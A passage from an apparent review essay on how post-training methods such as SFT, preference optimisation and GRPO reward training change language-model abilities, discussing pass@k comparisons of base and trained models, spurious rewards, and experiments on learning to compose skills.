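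The GSM8K results fit the claim well. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that short could hardly teach a model arithmetic, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Raising the score further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did not substantially improve on that.

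The researchers also compared models before and after their developers' post-training. They got at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, and that took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%.

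On these figures, post-training made strong performance much easier to reach and raised the best score the researchers found. The higher best score needs some caution because SmolLM3's post-training data included the training sets for both tests. The method also gives only upper limits on program length, since someone may find a shorter program. It doesn't count the work of finding one, and a developer could use a great deal of computing power searching for a very small change.

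As with NVIDIA's models, some of the gain can come before tuning starts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 23.5 on maths tests after 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. A short second stage, called midtraining, used a larger share of science and maths text and brought the total to about 6 trillion tokens. The maths average rose to 59.8, and the average on coding tests rose from 19.8 to 31.9. The developers count the result as a base model, so a comparison that starts there leaves out a gain larger than many that researchers credit to tuning.

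### The same model on exams and as an agent

The two clearest comparisons involving a leading model of its time both used GPT-4, and at first sight they contradict each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of exams such as the SAT, the LSAT and Advanced Placement tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. Scores on individual exams changed more. Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, but some of these exams had only a few dozen questions, so a few answers could change the score substantially.

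METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the other comparison in March 2024. It tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks from 12 groups, using the model as an agent that chose an action, saw the result and chose the next one until it finished the task. In some tasks the agent had to repair a faulty server, build a small website or write code to solve puzzles. In others it had to answer difficult factual questions or make rough numerical estimates, and these question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the score. METR had not used any of the tasks in its own development work and believed that none were in GPT-4's pretraining data.

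An agent needs a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. METR first ran different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, which could run Python code and shell commands. For the base model, METR added a demonstration of an agent at work to the prompt. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
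|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's full set of tools, with a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate about sixfold, a gain comparable to replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. In the last row, the agent had extra tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also generated eight possible actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. These additions together raised the success rate by only eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

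METR's main caution about the first row is that its researchers spent only a day or two prompting the base model, and they thought better prompts would probably narrow the gap. Prompts and scaffolds clearly mattered, since two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences. METR picked tasks of suitable difficulty for the agents of the time, and kept some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once.

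Further work might have added more than eight points because the study had other limitations. METR could tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed SFT but not reinforcement learning, and it also left many known techniques untried. METR still advised evaluators to tune models for following instructions and basic agent work before testing them.

The exam and agent results are compatible because the exam setup removed most of the difficulties that tuning helps with. OpenAI's prompts included worked problems with explanations and answers, which showed the base model what kind of text to produce. The model wrote one explanation for each question, and software extracted the answer letter from it. The model didn't have to follow an instruction, recover from a mistake or decide when it was finished. OpenAI left essays and other free-response questions out of the comparison because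 its method for them probably favoured the model that could follow instructions.

An agent gets no such help after the prompt. It has to give a valid command, interpret the output and choose a sensible next step, perhaps dozens of times, and one bad step can ruin the attempt. A base model that knows how to repair a server may still stop working on the task and produce text that reads like a technical forum. METR's figures fit this explanation, but the experiment did not separate formatting failures from failures of planning or knowledge, and it did not give the base model hundreds of attempts at each task.

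It is also unclear how much of the gain came from training on human preferences. OpenAI said it had tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but did not disclose the details of its data or training method. METR's experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all OpenAI's post-training up to June 2023.

### Preferring the correct solution

Preference training can raise scores on reasoning tasks when the preferred answer is the correct one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, started from Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had already tuned. They had the model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Without any human judging the pairs, they matched solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, and trained the model to prefer the right ones. The trained model then wrote new solutions for the next round of training.

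Ordinary DPO worked poorly here. It rewards the model for widening the gap between the two solutions, and the gap can widen even while the correct solution becomes less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the correct solution and cuts that of the wrong one to a hundredth. The correct solution has gained fiftyfold relative to the wrong one, so DPO treats this as progress. The researchers saw the probability of correct solutions fall in this way, and added a second term to the loss:

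loss = −log σ(β log[*q*(*w*)/*p*(*w*)] − β log[*q*(*l*)/*p*(*l*)]) − α log *q*(*w*)/|*w*|

In this formula, *w* is the correct solution, *l* is the wrong one, *p* is the model at the start of the round and *q* is the model in training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, |*w*| is the length of the correct solution in tokens, and α and β are settings. The first term is DPO, and the second directly raises the probability of the correct solution, as SFT would.

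| Training applied to Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the added term, four rounds | 81.6% |

The same method raised the score on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 12.5% to 20.8%, and on a test of school science from 77.8% to 86.7%. Training on wrong solutions as well as right ones seems to have helped. SFT on correct solutions alone also raised the probability of wrong ones.

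Much of the GSM8K improvement was in reliability. The starting model already scored 70.7% when the researchers took its most common answer from 32 attempts at each problem. The trained model beat that score with a single attempt, but the starting model may have produced the right answer at least once on many more problems. Pang and colleagues also included a human-written solution among the correct ones for each problem, so the model was not learning only from its own attempts.

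Meta reported 56.8% on GSM8K for the base version of Llama 2 70B with eight worked examples in its prompt. The tuned version scored 55.6% with no examples. The prompts differed, so a gap of one point means little, but Meta's SFT and RLHF do not seem to have improved the model's math ability much beyond what a good prompt could bring out. Training the tuned version on correct and incorrect solutions then added 26 points to its score.

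*LegalDrill* (2026) cites four further papers from 2024 and 2025 that suggest repeated rounds of DPO can improve reasoning. The preference pairs in these methods may come from the model's interaction with an environment or with a stronger teacher model. If they come from interaction with a teacher, any new ability may come from the teacher too, as with SFT on a stronger model's responses.

### What human preferences have been shown to add

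There is a strong case that preference training improves behaviour. Tuned models answer the request, cover more of the relevant points in one reply and avoid harmful answers much more often. These improvements make the model more useful, but a prompt can reproduce many of them in a good base model.

The evidence that human preferences add reasoning ability is much weaker. Pang and colleagues note that earlier methods of repeated preference training brought only moderate gains on standard reasoning tests, and sometimes losses. After preference training, InstructGPT also scored lower on some benchmarks, and GPT-4's exam average barely changed. One likely reason is that people and models who judge answers by how they look can reward a confident, well-organised solution that is wrong, as GPT-4o did with the LIMA-style maths answers. Where preference methods brought large gains in maths, the researchers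 had chosen the preference pairs by checking the answers.

The maths and agent results contradict the strong version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training as a whole changes only style. They are consistent with a weaker version, which holds that much of what post-training brings out is already in the pretrained model and often takes very little information to reach. In Li and Liu's terms, most of these results look like elicitation, but without pass@k tests of the base models at large *k* they do not rule out capability creation.

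## Could the base model already solve what reward training makes it solve?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the result that started this dispute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model with rewards alone, without demonstrations or human preferences, which raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition fivefold.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model explored. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model received equally weighted rewards for using the tags and for a correct answer, which a program checked. Training used GRPO for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and sixteen attempts per question.

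AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from a competition for American school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer across sixteen attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common. One intermediate version stopped halfway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the first line. Part of the growth came after about 8,200 steps, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

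DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the model had developed advanced strategies that nobody had taught it. But the base model's score of 15.6% is an average for one attempt, so it doesn't show how many of the 30 problems the model could solve in hundreds of attempts, or whether the model sometimes checked its work before reward training.

### Giving the base model more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions at many values of *k*. For maths, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another school competition. Both versions received the same prompt,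 without worked examples.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models clearly scored higher than the base models. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually passed them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind as *k* increased.

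The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, which shows how the model changed over time. They used GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of hard competition problems, and tested the model on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
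| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the training problems, accuracy on one attempt quadrupled while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

The size of the fall varied. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7% after training, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, all six scored slightly above the base model. Their results support a near-tie at large *k* more firmly than a general loss. Even a near-tie is striking, because the same training raised pass@1 on the new problems by 14 to 18 points.

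The starting models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved, which a tie in the averages would not show by itself. On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

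### Were the base model's successes real?

AIME answers can be guessed, so AIME is a poor test at large *k* unless someone checks the reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked it for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of its 25.

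For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of the hardest. Leaving out one unclear case, they found sound reasoning for five of six, compared with four of six for the trained model. These numbers are small, and the standard for sound reasoning was not always strict. One of the two base-model solutions printed in full concerns a town of 900 residents and the things they own. The model reached a negative number of people, noticed that this was impossible, and tried again, so some self-checking existed before reward training. Its final answer, 73, is right, but it made two errors that cancelled out. It added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later wrote 805 where its own figures give 905.

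Programming gives better evidence, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and on maths problems with images. The starting models in those experiments were already instruction-tuned or had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the results show what reward training added to those models, not to a base model.

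Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the text is predictable to the model. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on the most predictable of its own. This suggests that the base model could already have written those answers, but an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones at the decisive steps.

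Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This distilled model stayed well above the base model at every *k*, while a reward-trained version of the same base model did not. If pass@k simply favoured base models, the distilled model should have lost its lead too. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation gives the model new ways of reasoning from its teacher, and that current reward training mostly makes the model's existing ones easier to sample.

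### A proof with strong assumptions

Wu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for such a limit. They define a model's support as the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. If the starting model *p*₀ gives a correct response a probability of exactly zero, that response never appears in training, never earns a reward and stays at zero. The support of the trained model *q* therefore lies inside that of the starting model:

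supp(*q*) ⊆ supp(*p*₀)

The argument requires probabilities of exactly zero, which a softmax almost never produces, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires that the model train only on its own attempts, so it does not cover training that includes a teacher's solutions. A related proof in the same work assumes its conclusion by considering only distributions that are zero wherever the starting model is zero. It also treats each question separately, but in a real network, successes on some questions can enable the model to solve others, as in Qu's experiment with a small Gemma model.

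Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold and count the problems each model solves within a large number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 for most tests. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long reward training, solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Both models solved another 2,388. AceReason-Nemotron, a model with seven billion weights, gained 28 problems and lost 56. Every trained model they compared lost more problems in total than it gained, although the larger models gained and lost very few.

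Most of these starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the counts do not show how the trained models compare with a base model. Guessing may also explain some of the losses. One puzzle asks about family relationships, and there are few words for relatives, so a model that tries enough of them will eventually give the right one. On this puzzle, the starting model's success rate rose from 14% on one attempt to 100% within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model's rose from 84% to 88%.

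### Rewards that carry no information

Another way to test whether the base model already had an ability is to train it with a signal that could not have taught that ability. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one run, each answer was scored 1 or 0 at random, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect label raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

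The later version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random scores, which contain no mathematics, to a detail of GRPO. The algorithm limits how far an update can move a token's probability, as a proportion of its earlier value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so the limit never stops its rise. As a result, the upward and downward pushes from random scores no longer cancel, and the model's frequent behaviors become more frequent.

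Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when they include such code. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. OLMo 2 7B, a model from another developer, gained substantially only from true rewards. The same researchers report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training.

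Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes these results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination fully explains the gains. It reports experiments that trained on datasets not listed among the sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and it attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs.

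On any of these accounts, random rewards did not teach Qwen mathematics. But if the model was recalling answers, the result shows that it had memorized them, not that it could already reason its way to them. A gain on one model family is also not enough to show a gain in ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that several papers compared their trained models with base-model scores that were too low, and that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, which requires no training.

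### Reaching similar scores without training

If reward training mainly makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tests this using a power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to some power α and rescales the results to add up to one:

*q*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*)^α

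With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. The power distribution favours answers that are likely as a whole, whereas lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, sharpens the choice of each token separately. Lowering the temperature can therefore favour a likely token even when every answer that follows from it is unlikely.

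This distribution can't be calculated exactly because there are too many possible answers. The method approximates it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that repeatedly proposes a change to the current draft and accepts or rejects it according to the draft's probabilities before and after the change. The base model supplied all of these probabilities without further training, an answer key or a reward. Sampled this way, its accuracy on a single final answer matched that of a leading reward-training method and sometimes exceeded it.

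That is strong evidence that many good solutions were already among the base model's most likely answers. The method needs more computing for every question because it generates and discards a lot of text, whereas reward training does most of its computing once, up front.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) looks inside the models instead. The researchers had a base model write the text, guided by a reasoning model, one already trained to produce long chains of thought. When the reasoning model's signals called for a particular kind of reasoning step, the researchers nudged the base model's internal activity in the direction associated with that kind of step. For reasoning models made with reinforcement learning, this recovered roughly 76% of the performance. It recovered far less for models distilled from a stronger one, which fits the contrast that Yue and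 colleagues found.

The experiment suggests that the base model could already carry out the steps but could not choose the right time to use them. Whether that counts as already having the ability is less clear. Deciding when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of solving a hard problem, and in this experiment the trained model still made those decisions.

### How training loses solutions

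Pass@k cannot fall under the exact formula for reward and drift, but it does fall in practice. Zhou (2026) explains why in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* and uses the term "pass@k inversion" for when a model gets better on one attempt but worse on many.

Reward training has trouble with what Zhou calls boundary problems, which the base model solves on fewer than 10% of attempts but would probably solve at least once in a few hundred. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples attempts in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer and so give GRPO no signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights and concentrating the model's probability on fewer answers. The rare correct solution may become even rarer before the model has sampled it often enough for training to reinforce it.

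To show the effect on the scores, Zhou imagines that training ends with the model committing entirely to either its right or its wrong approach. Take a test with one fairly easy problem and one boundary problem:

| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 20% of the time, commits to the right approach | 20% | 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Right 1% of the time, commits to the wrong approach | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
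| Average | 10.5% | 50% | 96% | 50% |

The gain on the first problem barely changes the score at 256 attempts, because the base model would almost certainly have solved it by then. The loss on the second barely changes the score at one attempt. The same training therefore looks like a large success when measured at one attempt and a large failure at 256. Real training is less extreme, and Zhou does not claim that GRPO must end this way.

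Several of Yue and colleagues' results fit this account. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 attempts, which gives rare solutions more chances to appear, improved pass@k slightly at large *k*. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap, which is expected if some solutions had almost disappeared. Adding a weak drift penalty to the whole run left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower.

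Before training on a problem, Zhou's remedy samples eight attempts from the base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual, without the penalty. If none is, the remedy ignores the reward and applies the penalty, which holds the model close to the base model on that problem. With Qwen2.5-7B and three repeated runs, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at large *k* compared with ordinary GRPO. In a separate study of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO made the model fail boundary problems that it could still solve with the remedy. The remedy preserves solutions the base model already had but does not find new ones.

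Wu and colleagues found that a small distilled model lost the ability to solve more and more of a set of olympiad problems as they trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. After 30 steps, it could solve 13 problems it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve 22 that it had solved. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. A developer who keeps training because pass@1 is still rising may not notice the decline.

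The losses matter most when another stage of training follows. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that reward training on one objective can make behaviour that would succeed on a later objective too rare to sample. In recipes with many stages, like NVIDIA's, an early stage could therefore limit what the model can learn in a later one.

### Counting only sound reasoning

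Wen and colleagues gave the first major reply to Yue and colleagues in June 2025. They argued that base models catch up with reward-trained models at large *k* partly because they reach right answers through bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, leaves out answers whose reasoning is wrong or incomplete.

The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times. They reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if any, most or all of the judgements were favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

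On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of *k*. The AIME 2025 result is more important, because that test appeared after Qwen2.5's training data ended and the base model cannot have memorised it. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon solved most problems with sound reasoning. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training, on maths problems with whole-number answers, did not prepare it for physics questions with free-form answers.

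They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let *c* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let *a* be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, *b* the chance that flawed reasoning does, and *s* the standard deviation of the scores. In a large group, the average GRPO score is:

correct reasoning: (1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*)/*s*

flawed reasoning: −*c*(*a* − *b*)/*s*

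If *a* is greater than *b*, correct reasoning scores above average and flawed reasoning scores below it. With *c* = 0.2, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the two scores are about 1.46 and −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more common even though the reward isn't based on the reasoning itself. The assumption that *a* is greater than *b* can fail if the model has learned a shortcut that often gives the right answer.

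This argument is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because it shows that training elicits sound reasoning the model already samples, not that it produces reasoning the base model could never sample. The timing also suggests elicitation. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved notably within the first 20 steps, which is very little time to learn new mathematics. Even late in training, many right answers to the easier training problems still came with flawed reasoning.

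A judge that penalises missing steps will favour the longer, more explicit answers that reward training encourages, so part of the gap may come from how fully each model writes out its work. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

Still, the AIME 2025 result counts against Yue and colleagues' strongest claim, that all the reasoning paths of reward-trained models already exist in their base models. If the trained model solves more problems with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts, it must solve some that the base model does not. By Li and Liu's definition, this counts as capability creation at that budget. With more attempts, the base model might solve those problems too, and the result would then be elicitation.

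Flawed reasoning cannot explain the results on programming. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers found that it kept outperforming its starting model on LiveCodeBench v6, a recent set of contest problems, at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Wu and colleagues later tested the seven-billion-parameter version and its starting model on the same benchmark with 2,048 attempts per problem. The starting model solved 64.1% of the problems and the trained model solved 63.4%.

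## When does reward training produce a skill the base model did not have?

It is hard to tell from contest problems whether reward training produced a new skill, because researchers rarely know how many similar problems the base model saw in pretraining. Several groups have instead invented tasks and controlled what the model knew before reward training. In some of these experiments, models that knew every step of a task learned to combine the steps, but in others the same kind of training achieved nothing. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training.

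### Learning to combine known steps

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by reordering or filtering its characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess from the name what a function did. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a base model but could not have learned these functions in its earlier training.

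The first stage taught the model the functions one at a time. The researchers gave it a function's definition and had it work out the function's output for a given string. They kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to memorize what each function did. This method, SFT on a model's own correct answers, is called rejection fine-tuning.

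The second stage taught the model to combine functions. Given func_2(func_16(x)), the model had to apply func_16 to the string x and then func_2 to the result. The researchers used GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 for anything else. They trained on combinations from one group of functions and tested on combinations from another, so memorising particular pairs would not help. As alternatives, they tried reward training on single functions and rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs.

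| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The result for three functions is the most informative, because the model had trained only on pairs. Accuracy also rose from 1% to 15% on four functions, with some improvement on five. The model had evidently learned something general about working through nested functions. Before reward training, its mistakes often came from ignoring the nesting or confusing how the functions were related. Afterwards, 55% of its failures came from getting a single function wrong.

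Rejection fine-tuning on the pairs is close to the comparison that Li and Liu recommended, since it trains on successful attempts without reinforcement learning. It did much worse than GRPO, perhaps partly because GRPO, unlike rejection fine-tuning, also makes wrong attempts less likely.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training on the string functions, a model that had learned the single steps of Countdown but had never trained on combining them scored 35% on three-step problems.

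The starting model solved about 5% of the three-function problems, so the ability was not completely absent. But Yuan and colleagues also report large gains in pass@k on hard combinations where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. They argue that ordinary benchmarks hide such gains because they mix easy and hard problems. The starting model can already solve many of these problems in a few hundred attempts, and training can only make it more reliable on those.

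### Practising the parts is not enough

Other researchers have found that rewards for separate skills do not teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which did not require the models to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills helped less with combined tasks.

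*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems that a program could check, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A model with 4 billion weights solved 40.3% of three-part problems after ordinary reward training and 69.4% after training on two-part problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees, with each branch standing for a smaller calculation. After reward training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and use arrangements of operations they had not seen. They first learned balanced trees, which divide the calculation evenly between two branches. They remained unreliable on trees with most of the calculation on the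 right, such as 8 − (6 ÷ (3 − 1)).

Two studies contradict the idea that rewards alone can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of problems in a finite number system, using each result in the next problem. Reward training on chains of three to five problems worked well if the earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem separately. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied models that write small programs and found that the ability to combine operations came from a handful of SFT examples that no shortcut could solve. Reward training preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

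Abdulsalam (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a model pretrained from scratch on chains of symbol replacements. After training with rewards for only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Gains from rejection fine-tuning levelled off after early progress, much as they had for Yuan and colleagues.

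### A complete solution has to turn up

Qu's explanation for the conflicting results is based on measuring the steps and the complete solution separately before reward training. Qu scores the steps by the weakest one because a single unreliable step can spoil a solution. The researcher should also set the thresholds in advance and check whether the reasoning is sound in a sample of the model's correct answers.

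These measurements suggest what reward training can do. If the model performs the steps well and already produces complete solutions, training should mostly make it do so more reliably, which Qu calls amplification. If it performs the steps well but rarely combines them, it is composition-limited, and training can help it solve more problems, if the model succeeds often enough to earn rewards. If it does poorly on both measures, it is acquisition-limited and probably needs new examples first.

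To test this, Qu gave three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48210 gives 82104 and then 12104. Every problem used both F and G and needed two to four operations in total. Before the reward training, Qu gave copies of each model different amounts of supervised training. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

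| Supervised training | pass@1 before rewards | pass@1 after rewards | pass@64 before rewards | pass@64 after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

The model in the second row carried out each operation perfectly in isolation, but 150 GRPO updates did not improve it. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the same result. A hundred combined examples were enough to produce some successes, and reward training then greatly increased both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, so most of the gain was in pass@1.

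Gemma was the exception because it had occasionally solved a training problem, which gave it successes to learn from. A test on separate problems can miss such rare successes.

Knowing both operations still mattered. After the same 100 combined examples, models that had practised only F stayed at zero through reward training, while models that had practised both operations reached between 31% and 98%. But Qu has not shown that testing individual steps predicts the outcome better than counting complete solutions. The experiment also used small models and a task with only two operations.

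Qu's results suggest why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where *Select and Improve* did not. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the easiest combinations, while *Select and Improve* trained on chains of at least three problems, and a model that had never seen a chain may have failed every attempt. This difference does not explain why Ma and Anand found no gain in depth, so the dispute over depth remains open.

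### Chess, where every move can be checked

Chess is a more realistic task in which researchers can still control the training data and check every step. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on games people played online. They next used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in the puzzle.

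Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, they found a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the model and the amount of training:

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*₀)

*R* is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty after reward training. *L* is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the pretrained model predicts moves in new human games. *N* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, and *C* is the computing power spent on reward training. *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount. The researchers fitted the functions *f* and *g* to their results.

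Under this law, each tenfold increase in *C* raises the score by the same amount, *g*. A model that predicts human games better ends up with a higher score after the same reward training. Models pretrained on more tokens also improve faster, because *g* grows with *T*. The law holds only while scores are well below their ceiling. The researchers found a similar pattern in maths, using 14 versions of a one-billion-weight language model, each pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

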